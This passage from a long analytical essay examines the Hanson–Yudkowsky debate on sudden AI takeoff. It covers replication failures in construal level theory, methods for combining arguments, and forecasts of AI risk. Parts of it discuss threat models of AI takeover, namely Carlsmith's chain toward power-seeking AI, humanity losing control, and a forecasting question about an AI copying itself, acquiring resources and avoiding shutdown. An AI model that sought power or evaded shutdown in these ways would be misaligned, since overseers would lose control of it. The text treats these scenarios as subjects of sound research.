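Ngo doubted Yudkowsky's theory because it had made so few predictions. During the 2008 debate, Hanson had raised a broader doubt about forecasters. In his 26 November post "Abstract/Distant Future Bias", he used new psychological research to argue that people picture the distant future in a distorted way, whatever concepts they start with.

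### Near and far

The research was on construal level theory, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope had been developing since 1998. According to the theory, people think about things more abstractly the further away those things seem. The distance can be in time or space, social (a stranger is further away than a friend), or a matter of how unlikely something is. A year before a friend's wedding, people think of well-dressed guests and the couple's love, but the day before, they think about what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan et al., 2015) gives a reason why this habit might be useful. A request to "play a CD" makes sense only to people who have CDs, while "play some music" makes sense almost anywhere.

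In 1998 Liberman and Trope asked 32 people to imagine doing everyday things either tomorrow or next year, and to choose between two descriptions of each. Locking a door, for example, could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". People who imagined next year chose the abstract description more often. In a later study, New York University students watched a video and described it in writing. Those who thought it came from the university's campus in Florence used more abstract language than those who thought it came from Manhattan. Another team had people practise identifying objects in fragmented pictures. Those who thought they had a 5% chance of having to take the real test later did better in practice than those who thought they had a 95% chance.

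Liberman and Trope reviewed this work in *Science* in 2008, and Hanson's post quoted findings from their review that bear more directly on forecasting. Students were more confident that an experiment would confirm a theory if they expected the experiment to take place further in the future. When people made predictions about a distant place, they relied more on the overall trend and less on a local departure from it. People were also more willing to choose a small chance of a large prize over a large chance of a small one when the bet was further in the future.

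### Hanson's inference

Hanson sorted the findings into two clusters. The near cluster contained the here and now, ourselves and our friends, likely local events, departures from trend, concrete details and safe, practical actions. The far cluster contained other places and times, strangers, unlikely global events, trends, abstract theories, confident predictions and risky actions in pursuit of grand values. He took the research to mean that thinking of anything in one cluster brings the rest of it to mind. But an event fifty years from now can be as local, messy and full of exceptions as anything happening today, so he concluded that people must be biased about both the present and the future.

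In the version that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, Hanson expected people who think about the distant future to be too confident and to rely too much on trends, theories and loose abstractions. They would assume that events unfold the same way across large regions, and would worry about a united group of untrustworthy outsiders. They would see history as leading inevitably to a global conflict with this group, as their theory had predicted, and would make risky plans to oppose it. Hanson asked readers whether this sounded familiar. The post did not name Yudkowsky, but his forecast of one AI with goals hostile to ours fits the description well.

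Hanson thought people neglect the more ordinary possibility that the future might contain trillions of quirky creatures not fundamentally different from us. They would care mostly about simple daily pleasures and mostly get along, in many uncoordinated cultures. He acknowledged that a bias toward seeing something doesn't make it false, but thought the bias should make people hesitate.

### Whether the opposite becomes likelier

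Yudkowsky objected that Hanson was trying to reverse stupidity. He argued that a bias toward a picture of the future with nine features doesn't imply that the future will lack all nine. He proposed a weaker conclusion, that people neglect futures containing at least one of Hanson's ordinary elements, such as quirky beings, peaceful ones or uncoordinated cultures. He admitted this was less poetic but said it painted a substantially different picture.

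A calculation supports him. If each of the nine features independently had an even chance of being true, the complete picture would have a probability of 1 in 512, and so would its complete opposite. The other 510 combinations mix the two. Somebody who had believed in the complete picture should therefore move almost all of that belief to the mixtures. In one mixture, many AIs trade peacefully with one another but have no use for people. In another, one AI takes over and turns out to be kind.

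Hanson replied that he believed people have an inborn tendency to keep adding compatible elements to a scenario, however many it already contains, though he said the research didn't seem to have tested this directly. If he was right, people overestimate the whole scenario by more than they overestimate any one of its parts. Yudkowsky could accept that without accepting Hanson's forecast of a peaceful future, which also combines many elements and needs evidence for each.

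If, as Hanson argued, people tend to imagine a united alien enemy whether or not one is coming, the popularity of such stories is almost no evidence about the future. But Yudkowsky had argued from how an AI's improvements might lead to further improvements, and Hanson's point doesn't change the strength of that argument. A bias might have led Yudkowsky to judge its steps too generously, but the research gave no way to estimate by how much.

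### Hanson's own trends

Hanson lists trends among the things people rely on too much when they think about the future. His own growth forecast extends a trend, treats the whole world as one economy and leaves out nearly all detail. He also gives very low odds to a sudden takeover by one AI, which is a confident prediction about something distant. If distance makes such forecasts attractive, he had as much reason to distrust his own as Yudkowsky's.

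Hanson could have answered that his rule "test near, apply far" protects forecasters from a tempting mistake regardless of why it is tempting. That answer works for the general ideas of growth economics, but it does little to defend the series of growth modes, which was largely his own work.

Hanson's warning is also hard to reconcile with the research behind the outside view. Kahneman's committee went wrong by thinking too concretely about its textbook, so if distance makes people rely on general patterns, it might improve such a forecast. The experiments showed that distance changed which information people used, but whether that makes a forecast worse depends on whether the trend or the exception is the better guide. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about which was the better guide for AI.

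### What became of the experiments

Construal level theory looked well supported in 2008, and the evidence for it soon appeared stronger. Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments from 106 papers. For the direct effect of distance on abstraction, they found an average effect size of 0.475, meaning the distant and near groups differed by a little under half a standard deviation. At that size, a random person from the distant group would give more abstract answers than a random person from the near group about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if distance made no difference. Independent laboratories found effects as large as those found by current and former members of Trope and Liberman's groups.

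But journals prefer positive results, so failed experiments often go unpublished. Soderberg and colleagues used trim and fill, which uses the pattern of results to estimate how many small or negative findings are missing. It added 39 findings and reduced the average to 0.299. They noted that unreliable measurements lower estimates, and hoped the two errors would roughly cancel out.

There was reason to doubt a correction of this kind. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes how Kvarven and colleagues compared combined analyses of published studies with large multi-laboratory replications on 15 topics in psychology. The combined analyses gave effects nearly three times as large on average, and three methods of correcting for unpublished results, including trim and fill, did little to close the gap. The paper also cites researchers who found publication bias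 to be generally mild across medicine and psychology, so one can't simply divide every published effect by three.

In 2024 Maier and colleagues reanalysed the construal data with a newer method and estimated the direct effect at close to zero. The psychology blog Replication Index, in *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth*, criticised this type of analysis because its starting assumptions can pull a real effect toward zero. But the blog's earlier post *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had used a different analysis to argue that the large literature contained no credible evidence of an effect, and had predicted that a planned international replication would find none either.

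*Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, April 2026) reports the replication. Between July 2023 and October 2024, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people, nearly three thousand for each kind of distance. Participants chose between concrete and abstract descriptions of everyday actions, as in the 1998 experiment. The researchers repeated one earlier experiment on time and one on space as closely as they could. They found no suitable experiments to repeat for the other two kinds of distance, so they designed similar new ones.

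| Kind of distance | What people imagined | Original effect | Effect in the replication (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Doing things tomorrow or next year | 0.92 (32 people) | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) |
| Space | Doing things in a new flat nearby or in a distant city | 0.55 (68 people) | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) |
| Social | A similar or a very different person doing things | No original | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) |
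| Likelihood | Helping a friend who has a 95% or a 5% chance of needing to move | No original | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) |

People who imagined next year chose 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19 on average, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. The effect of social distance was the opposite of the one predicted, because the abstract descriptions also tended to sound nicer and people chose nicer descriptions for somebody like themselves. Adjusting for this reduced the effect of social distance to 0.006 and raised the effect of time to 0.12, which is still very small.

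Calderon and colleagues also calculated that detecting an effect of 0.08 four times out of five takes nearly 5,000 participants. Earlier experiments typically had about 70. If the true effect were that small, a typical earlier experiment would have detected it only about 5% of the time, and the many positive results in the literature would be hard to explain without selective reporting.

Defenders of the theory argue in a commentary, *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, that the failure was due to inattentive participants, participants who were not answering in their native language, poor translations, and confusing or weak descriptions of distance. They report a reanalysis and a new experiment that both show an effect of temporal distance. Some of these criticisms have a basis, since 17% of the participants could not correctly recall what they had imagined. But excluding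 those people left the estimate for time at 0.08, and the effects did not vary detectably by country or language. A different measure of abstraction might still show a larger effect, because the replication used only one.

More than one project has found this failure. SIPS's *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a conference, reran 20 randomly chosen studies with 2.5 times as many participants as the originals and reported that 19 did not replicate.

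### What is left of the argument

The international replication tested only whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Hanson also relied on other effects, such as greater confidence in theories and greater reliance on trends, which Soderberg's team had also found to be of medium size. These effects could exist even if abstraction has little to do with them. The evidence on other such effects is mixed. *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment* reports four large experiments that found no systematic effect of distance in time, although social distance did affect people's judgements.

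Hanson's conclusion, however, depended on a general link between kinds of distance, not just a few separate effects. He reasoned that thinking about anything far brings everything else far to mind, so thinking about a distant date also makes people imagine strangers, global conflict and unlikely events. He based this on construal level theory. If a year's distance barely changes how people describe locking a door, there is little reason to think a takeoff's date explains why somebody expects a hostile AI. The experiments also compared tomorrow with next year, whereas Hanson applied their results to events decades away.

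This counts against Hanson's standard for vetted concepts too. By 2015 construal level theory met that standard better than most ideas in the debate, and its experiments were short enough for anyone to repeat. But its researchers had mostly reported successes from small samples, so their number was falsely reassuring. Growth economics may not have the same fault, since economists argue over shared public data instead of collecting small private samples. Still, the number of researchers who have used a concept is a poor measure of how well they have tested it, which also depends on how easily their tests could have failed and whether anyone would have published the failures.

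### Forecasts of when AI will arrive

Evidence from forecasts of AI itself would bear more directly on Hanson's worry. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, and found that the most common answer was 15 to 25 years from the time of the prediction. They concluded that experts contradicted one another considerably, and that their predictions resembled those of non-experts and older ones that had already failed. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the comparison of experts with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. This removed the support for their conclusion that the two groups made similar predictions, but the 15-to-25-year result did not depend on that comparison.

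Forecasts that keep putting AI about twenty years away could come from bias or from an honest forecaster. That date is close enough to be exciting and too far off for the forecaster to be proved wrong soon. But someone who believes that AI has a 3.4% chance of arriving in any given year will also always give it about an even chance of arriving within twenty years, because 0.966 multiplied by itself twenty times is about one half. This forecaster's mistake is failing to learn from the years without AI, which is the problem Davidson's formula was designed to correct. People who expect AI soon may also be more likely to publish a prediction, which would make the sample unrepresentative.

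None of this isolates an effect of distance. That would require comparing the same people's forecasts of near and distant events to see whether they were more overconfident about the distant ones. The overconfidence that Hanson attributed to distance also appears in near-term forecasts. Buehler's overconfident students were mostly making predictions about tasks that they expected to finish within days. Armstrong and Sotala's sample concerns when AI will arrive, so it can't show whether people exaggerate how sudden a takeoff would be or how likely one AI is to win.

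## One strong argument against many weak ones

In "What Core Argument?", posted on 10 December 2008, near the end of the debate, Hanson wrote that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument, but that there wasn't much there. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world would have to multiply its capability by more than 10²⁰, or about sixty doublings. To do that in a week, it would have to double every 2.8 hours. He said that the vast majority of AI researchers and growth economists would not expect anything like this, and neither would anyone using the usual historical comparisons.

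The only argument Hanson saw on the other side was the self-improvement loop, which he had already answered with his imaginary business plan. He added that dozens of factors usually affect one another and still add up to ordinary exponential growth, so a model with only two factors that speed each other up can easily reach infinity on paper. A real foom would need a loop much stronger than everything that slows it down.

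Yudkowsky denied that he expected twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He imagined some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then a hundredfold to millionfold gain before it mastered molecular manufacturing, and more after that. He also thought an AI could go well beyond human ability just by correcting visible flaws in human thinking, such as the time scientists spend chasing red herrings. Hanson answered that noticing a car's bumper is too heavy doesn't tell anyone how to make a car.

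Yudkowsky had an odd reason for considering a takeoff of a week. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10¹⁵ sequential operations in a week and about 10¹⁹ in a century. He considered this a narrow range, so he thought an AI's takeoff would probably need either less than a week or more than a century, and that a faster AI would overtake one that needed more than a century. He called this a fairly naive version of the argument. Like his claim about faster chip researchers, it leaves out the time spent waiting for experiments and factories.

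### Several routes to the same place

Yudkowsky did not accept that everything depended on one loop. He described his case as a disjunction, a set of reasons of which only one need hold. He compressed three of them into slogans short enough for a T-shirt:

- If computing power per dollar doubles every eighteen months, what happens when computers do the research?
- People's brains are very similar to chimpanzees' but far more capable, so ability must rise steeply in that region.
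- People have only four times the brain volume of chimpanzees, and an AI might suddenly get a thousand times as much computing power.

He thought any one of these alone could lead to a sudden takeoff. He also noted, citing the psychologist Robyn Dawes, that listing alternatives makes a case sound weak. A prosecutor rarely tells a jury that the defendant killed out of greed or jealousy or revenge, even though three possible motives make guilt more probable than one.

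Yudkowsky also argued that different AIs would find it hard to trade parts of their minds, and that biological humans could hardly use such parts at all. Even if Hanson was right and AIs shared their improvements freely and raced ahead together, he thought people would still be left behind. He feared that outcome too, though it isn't a foom.

Hanson saw one weak argument opposed by many considerations, while Yudkowsky saw several arguments that could each succeed on its own. How much the number of arguments matters depends on how one combines them.

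### What five weak arguments add up to

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, by how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky gave the example of an ideal reasoner who knows that a coin is fair but, after seeing some evidence, reports an 80% chance that it landed heads. The reasoner's odds have gone from 1:1 to 4:1, so the evidence must have a likelihood ratio of 4. If a second ideal reasoner hears this, adds independent evidence and arrives at 25%, or odds of 1:3, the new evidence must favour tails by 12 to 1.

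Independent pieces of evidence multiply. Suppose a forecaster begins with Hanson's 1% for a sudden takeover by one AI, which is odds of 1:99.

| Evidence in favour | Combined likelihood ratio | The 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| One strong argument, at 20 | 20 | 17% |
| Five independent weak arguments, at 2 each | 32 | 24% |
| Five weak arguments, where the last four mostly repeat the first and add only 1.1 each | 2.9 | 2.9% |

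The forecast from five independent arguments also holds up better when an argument fails. If one of the five turns out to be worthless, the forecast falls from 24% to 14%, whereas losing the strong argument takes it from 17% back to 1%. But the last row shows that the five arguments' advantage depends almost entirely on their independence, since five people who repeat one newspaper story don't provide five pieces of evidence.

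### Sinick's conversion

Jonah Sinick, a mathematician by training who had worked for the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued on LessWrong in 2013 for relying on many weak arguments rather than a single strong one. He had spent a lot of time looking for one relatively strong argument for or against working on AI risk, and his view changed substantially whenever he learned something new. He noticed that other people, whose views on such questions held up better, relied on a number of arguments that each looked too weak to mention.

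Sinick's example was the claim that students who choose a quantitative subject at university earn more as a result. He gave six reasons, including the earnings of past graduates, the skills that well-paid jobs require, and conventional wisdom. Each has a decent counterargument. For example, past graduates may have earned more because they were more able to begin with. But if each counterargument has an even chance of defeating its argument, and these chances are independent, the probability that all six arguments fail is only (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Because the counterarguments overlap somewhat, Sinick settled on about 90% confidence in the claim.

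This calculation slightly overstates the support for the claim. It treats the claim as established if even one argument survives, but a weak argument that survives its counterargument is still weak. For example, the jobs could require quantitative skills that students already have from school.

Readers also questioned whether the weak arguments were independent. One pointed out that arguments for the same conclusion often depend on a shared assumption, and that people surrounded by one political camp will hear many weak arguments for its side. Sinick agreed that this was a serious weakness and gave an example. An investor likes a start-up because its sector is growing, colleagues recommend the sector, impressive people are joining it, and the product looks promising. If the sector is in a bubble, the bubble may have caused all four. He recommended using both approaches, and asking what four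 to eight separate things one would expect to see if the claim were true.

Yudkowsky also objected to Sinick's example of the physicist Roger Penrose, who doubted that ordinary computers could be intelligent. Sinick thought Penrose's doubts deserved a little weight because Penrose was such a deep thinker, even though Sinick had several fairly strong arguments against them. Yudkowsky replied that Penrose was wrong, that one could produce many weak arguments against him, and that a method which creates sympathy for a wrong conclusion is worrying. Sinick conceded that the weak arguments also counted against Penrose, but he wanted forecasts to keep a small chance of being wrong instead of rounding it down to zero. That seems right, though it has little to do with counting arguments.

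Listeners may also combine arguments badly. In *Important fact about how people evaluate sets of arguments*, a discussion about persuading people of AI risk, participants suggested that listeners judge a set of arguments by its average, or even by its weakest argument. If so, adding an argument with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to one with a ratio of 10 will make a case sound worse, even though the combined ratio is 15. One participant had concluded that a single strong argument beats many weak ones. That may be good advice for persuading people, but it doesn't tell a forecaster how to weigh the evidence.

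### Sequences and clusters

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, drew a related distinction in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each part and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at a decision from several perspectives and limits how much each can count according to its robustness, roughly the chance that its conclusion would survive further learning. So a shaky argument that one option is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than an equally shaky argument that it is ten times better.

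He compared a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research toward space colonization. A sequence thinker might halve the vaccine estimate twice, once for optimistic evidence and once for doubts about the organisation, and might cut the space estimate by 95%, 75%, 80% and another 95%. That leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate, so space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times higher. Guesses about the value of settling the galaxy can easily make it that high. A cluster thinker notes that one uncertain calculation favours space, while expert opinion, the quality of the organisation and the record of similar charities all favour vaccines, and chooses vaccines.

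Karnofsky gave several reasons for trusting clusters of arguments more when making a decision. One missing or badly estimated number can ruin a single model. Successful forecasting systems in finance and politics combine models so that no single one dominates. He also gave the example of a drunk person who concludes that jumping from a height is an excellent idea, and who should give the argument very little weight even if it looks flawless.

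Several readers thought the cap on weight could go wrong. Robert Wiblin imagined that both charities had been rated when people believed the solar system was all there was, and that astronomers then discovered a universe 10²² times larger. The space charity already had full marks for importance, so its rating would not change. He suspected that cluster thinking fails less often but fails worst in the cases that matter most. Nick Beckstead asked what happens when there are three arguments for an action (refusing would be weird, rude and against company policy) and one against it (it might cause a nuclear meltdown). Karnofsky answered that only extremely uncertain arguments should be unable to determine a decision, and that moderately certain ones can matter a great deal.

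Owen Cotton-Barratt argued that if two models give radically different answers with similar confidence, one of them is probably badly wrong, and the truth probably doesn't lie in the middle. This argument applies directly to combining Hanson's and Yudkowsky's forecasts.

Karnofsky thought the world needed more sequence thinking, because it makes assumptions visible, produces new ideas and can lead to understanding deep enough to predict things in radically unfamiliar conditions. In his experience, people who rely on cluster thinking hold reasonable views on subjects they barely know but improve less with study. Yudkowsky could claim this as support, since he thought a takeoff would be radically unfamiliar. But Karnofsky's condition was that people stress-test their understanding, and in 2008 there was little to test Yudkowsky's against. Karnofsky was also defending cluster thinking as a way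 to choose between options, and said that one can use it without forming a belief about how likely anything is. A donor might use it to decide whether to fund work on AI safety, but not to judge whether the chance of foom is 1% or 10%.

### Chains of required steps

One of Karnofsky's examples of sequence thinking was Hanson's case for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Hanson had listed ten conditions and given each a probability between 50% and 80%. The chance that all ten hold would be 0.1% if each were at 50%, and 11% if each were at 80%. Karnofsky worried that such estimates come out too high, because the author may have overlooked a condition or overrated one whose real probability is tiny.

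Yudkowsky worried about the opposite error, which he called the multiple-stage fallacy. His example was the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. At even odds for each, Trump's chance was about 2%, and he won. Yudkowsky thought that people who break an event into many stages tend to make three mistakes:

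- They don't fully allow for what they would have learned if the earlier stages had gone well.
- They hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%.
- They forget that the event might happen without some of the stages.

The first mistake can be very large. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of surviving each stage, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. Without knowing which he is, a forecaster would give him a 50% chance at every stage. But his chance of surviving all six is half of 0.9⁶, or about 27%, since the weak case adds almost nothing. A candidate who survives the early stages is almost certainly the strong one. One nomination doesn't prove that Silver's 2% was unreasonable, since 2% events sometimes happen.

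A common reply is that the multiplication itself is correct. One LessWrong commenter argued that the real errors are treating optional stages as required and failing to imagine oneself in the world where the earlier stages have already happened. Another reader found the idea useful mainly as a warning that people can deliberately make an event look unlikely by splitting it into more and more steps, because listeners are reluctant to call any step nearly certain.

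Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, made the best-known estimate of this kind for AI in 2021. He asked how likely it was that power-seeking AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the question into steps and gave each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly and affordably build AI that plans and acts with advanced abilities | 65% | 65% |
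| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that cause enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost control | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith avoided the most obvious mistake by making every step conditional on the earlier ones, but it is harder to judge whether he conditioned strongly enough. To put 40% on a permanent loss of control, he had to imagine a world that had built such systems, failed to make them safe and suffered huge damage, and then guess how often people would recover. His final figure of about 5% is what six steps of 61% each would give. Six steps of 80% would give 26%, and six of 90% would give 53%, so a moderate change at every step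 raises the answer five- or tenfold. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague, reviewed the report and put the total at 77% or more, with several steps close to certain. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his own figure to above 10%.

The multiple-stage fallacy describes ways a chain can mislead, but it doesn't show that any particular chain does. Someone who thinks 5% is too low still has to say which step is too low, or describe another route to the catastrophe. The main advantage of the table is that Soares and Carlsmith could see exactly where they disagreed, which they could not have done if each had only given a total.

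### Sets of alternatives

Lists of alternatives can mislead in the other direction. If a disaster could happen by any of ten independent routes, each with a 10% chance, the chance of at least one occurring is about 65%. A listener may find 10% a modest figure for each route, but if the right figure were 1%, the total would be about 10%.

Shared causes made Trump's chain more likely to succeed than simple multiplication suggested, but they make it less likely that at least one of several alternatives is true. Suppose each of Yudkowsky's three slogans has a 20% chance of being a sound reason to expect a sudden takeoff. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. Now suppose all three depend on the assumption that extra thinking keeps bringing gains well beyond the human level. Suppose also that this assumption has a 25% chance of being true, and that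 each slogan has an 80% chance of being sound if it is true and none otherwise. Each slogan still has a 20% chance, but the chance that at least one is sound falls to about 25%.

Yudkowsky's reasons overlap in this way. Two of the three come from the same comparison between people and chimpanzees, and he said that the list was disjunctive only "to some extent". More importantly, all three are reasons to expect a big and sudden gain in ability. None of them addresses the further condition that rivals fail to copy the gain in time.

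Hanson's arguments overlap too. Nearly all his evidence, from growth economics to Engelbart's team, comes from a world in which people did the thinking. If that matters as much as Yudkowsky supposed, the evidence would all become less reliable at once, like the investor's four reasons in a bubble. So it is hard to call either side's case one strong argument or many weak ones without first deciding how much its parts depend on each other.

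### Bringing the two sides together

If people disagree because they have heard different arguments, a long exchange should help. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, tested this in April and May 2023. Its tournament the previous summer had found large gaps between experts and generalist forecasters over threats to humanity. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which the institute published in March 2024, describes what happened when 22 people from the two camps worked together.

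The "concerned" group consisted of experts on AI and related risks. The sceptics were mostly superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The two groups read and discussed each other's arguments, and looked for questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
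|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.12% |

The two final figures differ by a factor of about 200 in odds. Eight independent arguments, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, would be enough to move a sceptic from one figure to the other. Yet the sceptics' median moved as if everything they had read and heard had a combined likelihood ratio of 1.2. Either they thought the arguments were very weak, or they had already taken them into account, or they thought the arguments all depended on the same doubtful assumptions.

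The researchers found little sign that the groups had failed to engage or misunderstood each other, since participants spent dozens of hours on the project. Different expectations about the next few years didn't explain much of the disagreement either. One of the best questions anyone found was whether independent evaluators would conclude by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the twenty-point gap.

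Changing the question made a much bigger difference. When asked about the next thousand years, and about outcomes that included a collapse in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics gave a median of 30% and the concerned group 40%. In odds, those figures differ by a factor of only 1.6. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, highlights this result. Because the period and the outcomes both changed, the result doesn't show which change narrowed the gap. But it suggests that many of the sceptics thought AI could be dangerous and doubted that things could go so badly so soon.

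The researchers attributed part of the remaining disagreement to differences in outlook that go beyond AI. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and that a claim as extreme as human extinction needs very strong evidence. The concerned group gave more weight to reasoning about what a more capable AI would do. Hanson and Yudkowsky differed in a similar way in 2008, with Hanson's position resembling that of the superforecasters.

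*Why They Disagree* (2025) used a program to collect and compare the arguments that prominent optimists and pessimists had made on Lex Fridman's podcast. Like the earlier collaboration, it found that the two sides disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts, and less about morals. The program can show where they disagree, but it can't settle how far the arguments on each side are independent. The collaboration's 22 participants had not settled that either after weeks of talking to each other.

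## What the 2008 models predicted and what happened

On 1 December 2008, during the debate, Yudkowsky listed predictions that Kurzweil had made in 1999 for the following decade, including that people would write mostly by dictation, cables would be disappearing, and drivers would let long-distance roads steer their cars. Hanson commented that scoring forecasts properly requires a probability for each one and somebody else's forecast of the same things. The posts that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted supply competing forecasts fairly well, because the two men disagreed about many things that would happen before any takeoff. But neither man gave many probabilities, apart from the odds of a sudden takeover.

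In 2023 a LessWrong member went through the book, picked out the predictions for which fifteen years had produced strong evidence, and asked whether someone who believed Hanson or someone who believed Yudkowsky would have been less surprised by that evidence. This is a reasonable substitute for probabilities, although readers disagreed with several of the verdicts.

### Emulation before hand-built AI

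Hanson forecast that emulation would come first. He accepted the opinion of most older AI researchers that writing a human-level AI by hand was many decades away, and he thought reasonable projections put emulation "about two to six decades" off, or between 2028 and 2068. Yudkowsky expected hand-built AI first but declined to name even a decade.

By late 2026 nobody had emulated a human brain, while AI systems could do a great deal that only people could do in 2008. Hanson's forecast that emulation would come first could still technically prove right, since no AI has clearly matched people at everything and the period in which he expected emulation has not yet begun. But emulation is now far behind AI and would have to overtake it. His main mistake was probably the first estimate, which he took from other people.

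Yudkowsky deserves only modest credit, because both men had pictured programmers building an intelligent program from insights. Developers instead write a fairly short learning procedure, and a neural network acquires most of its abilities by training on enormous amounts of data.

### Cyc

Hanson's best-known miss concerns Cyc, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat's project to give a computer common sense by entering facts by hand. Lenat's earlier program, Eurisko, had convinced him that programs learned slowly because they knew so little, and that people would have to type in knowledge until a program knew enough to read and ask questions for itself.

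In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson called this a reasonable view and praised the "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration" of what Lenat's team had collected. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat thought, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts and translate them into their own formats. But he saw little cause for optimism about human-level AI anytime soon, because Cyc held such a small fraction of common sense.

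Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained almost nothing but "fake knowledge". As a test, he proposed replacing every English name in the system with a random string and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well, but Cyc would be left with a few facts about simple mathematics. Hanson replied that a person whose every word was replaced with a random one couldn't hold a conversation either. This is a good answer to the test, but it doesn't defend Cyc. Language models also handle words as arbitrary numbers, and they learn from how the words occur together in a vast amount of text. Cyc had far fewer connections.

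Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. The company behind it still had customers in 2023 and advertised some 25 million entries, but the leading AI systems did not need them. Hanson had already softened his position a little in 2011, when he wrote that Cyc still didn't learn fast and that Lenat had perhaps "sought the wrong content or format".

### Content in a wider sense

Hanson's view of Cyc was one application of a broader claim. In "Shared AI Wins", he called it "pure fantasy" that anyone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. He used "architecture" to mean a system's most important and least modular features, and "content" to mean its many small, modular ones. He explained in the comments that content included anything that helps a mind direct its attention well, as well as facts such as the capital of France, and that an AI would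 have to "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage".

Yudkowsky answered a few days later that intelligence lies in the ability to learn rather than in a large store of facts. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and less computation than a person. A small group of programmers could teach it at first, and later it could draw on a huge pool of online data.

Language models partly match what Hanson and Yudkowsky each predicted. They learn from raw text with a general-purpose architecture, which is close to what Hanson called fantasy. But the text is a large share of everything people have written, so the models inherit a huge amount of human content, and nobody has trained a comparable system without it. Hanson was right that an AI would need this inheritance but wrong about how it would get it. Yudkowsky's claim that a well-designed mind could manage with much less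 data remains open, and nobody has found such a design.

### AlphaGo Zero

The two men argued about content again in 2017, when the AI company DeepMind released AlphaGo Zero. The program learned to play the board game Go better than any person by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it had surpassed what people had worked out about the game over centuries.

Yudkowsky thought that AlphaGo Zero favoured his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge was supposed to prevent rapid gains across many fields at once, but the program had discarded all human knowledge of Go and played better as a result. He anticipated the reply that Go is a closed system, in which a program can practise without observing the world. In that case, he said, Hanson's side should write down its new assumption, that the real world holds vital information AIs cannot absorb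 quickly, and watch for evidence against it. Hanson answered that AlphaGo Zero was a very small piece of evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could improve quickly without much content.

Hanson's answer is fair. If his view made a program like AlphaGo Zero nearly as likely as Yudkowsky's did, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and nobody should change their mind much. The program could also rediscover centuries of Go knowledge because the rules of Go determine exactly who has won. Very few problems outside games have such an exact measure of success.

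Later systems mostly support Hanson on this point. DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players see only part of the map, began by learning from human games. Language models begin with human writing. Since about 2024, developers have also trained them by trial and error on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. This is closer to AlphaGo Zero's training, but it happens after the models have learned from people. Yudkowsky's request for a written assumption was still a good one. Progress in fields where computers can't check the answers would test that assumption.

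### Insight or computing power

In his list of positions from 11 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that "intelligence is mostly about architecture" and that architecture is mostly about deep insights. During the 2011 debate he guessed that AI needed about ten more insights to reach the human level, and perhaps only one or two important ones.

Hanson doubted that there were enough insights for an AI to take over the world by finding one after another. In "Wrapping Up" he imagined twenty insights, each of which made a system twice as effective and so able to find the next. Together they would multiply its ability about a million times (2²⁰), which he considered nowhere near enough. He had seen AI researchers endlessly rearrange a few old architectural ideas while their systems were "starved for content". In 2011 he added that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to "implement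 old methods more vigorously".

That describes the following decade well. AlexNet, the image-recognition program that started the deep-learning boom in 2012, was a neural network of a fairly familiar kind. Its makers wrote it to run on graphics chips, so they could train a much larger network than before in about a week. The computation used in machine-learning projects then doubled roughly every six months until 2020.

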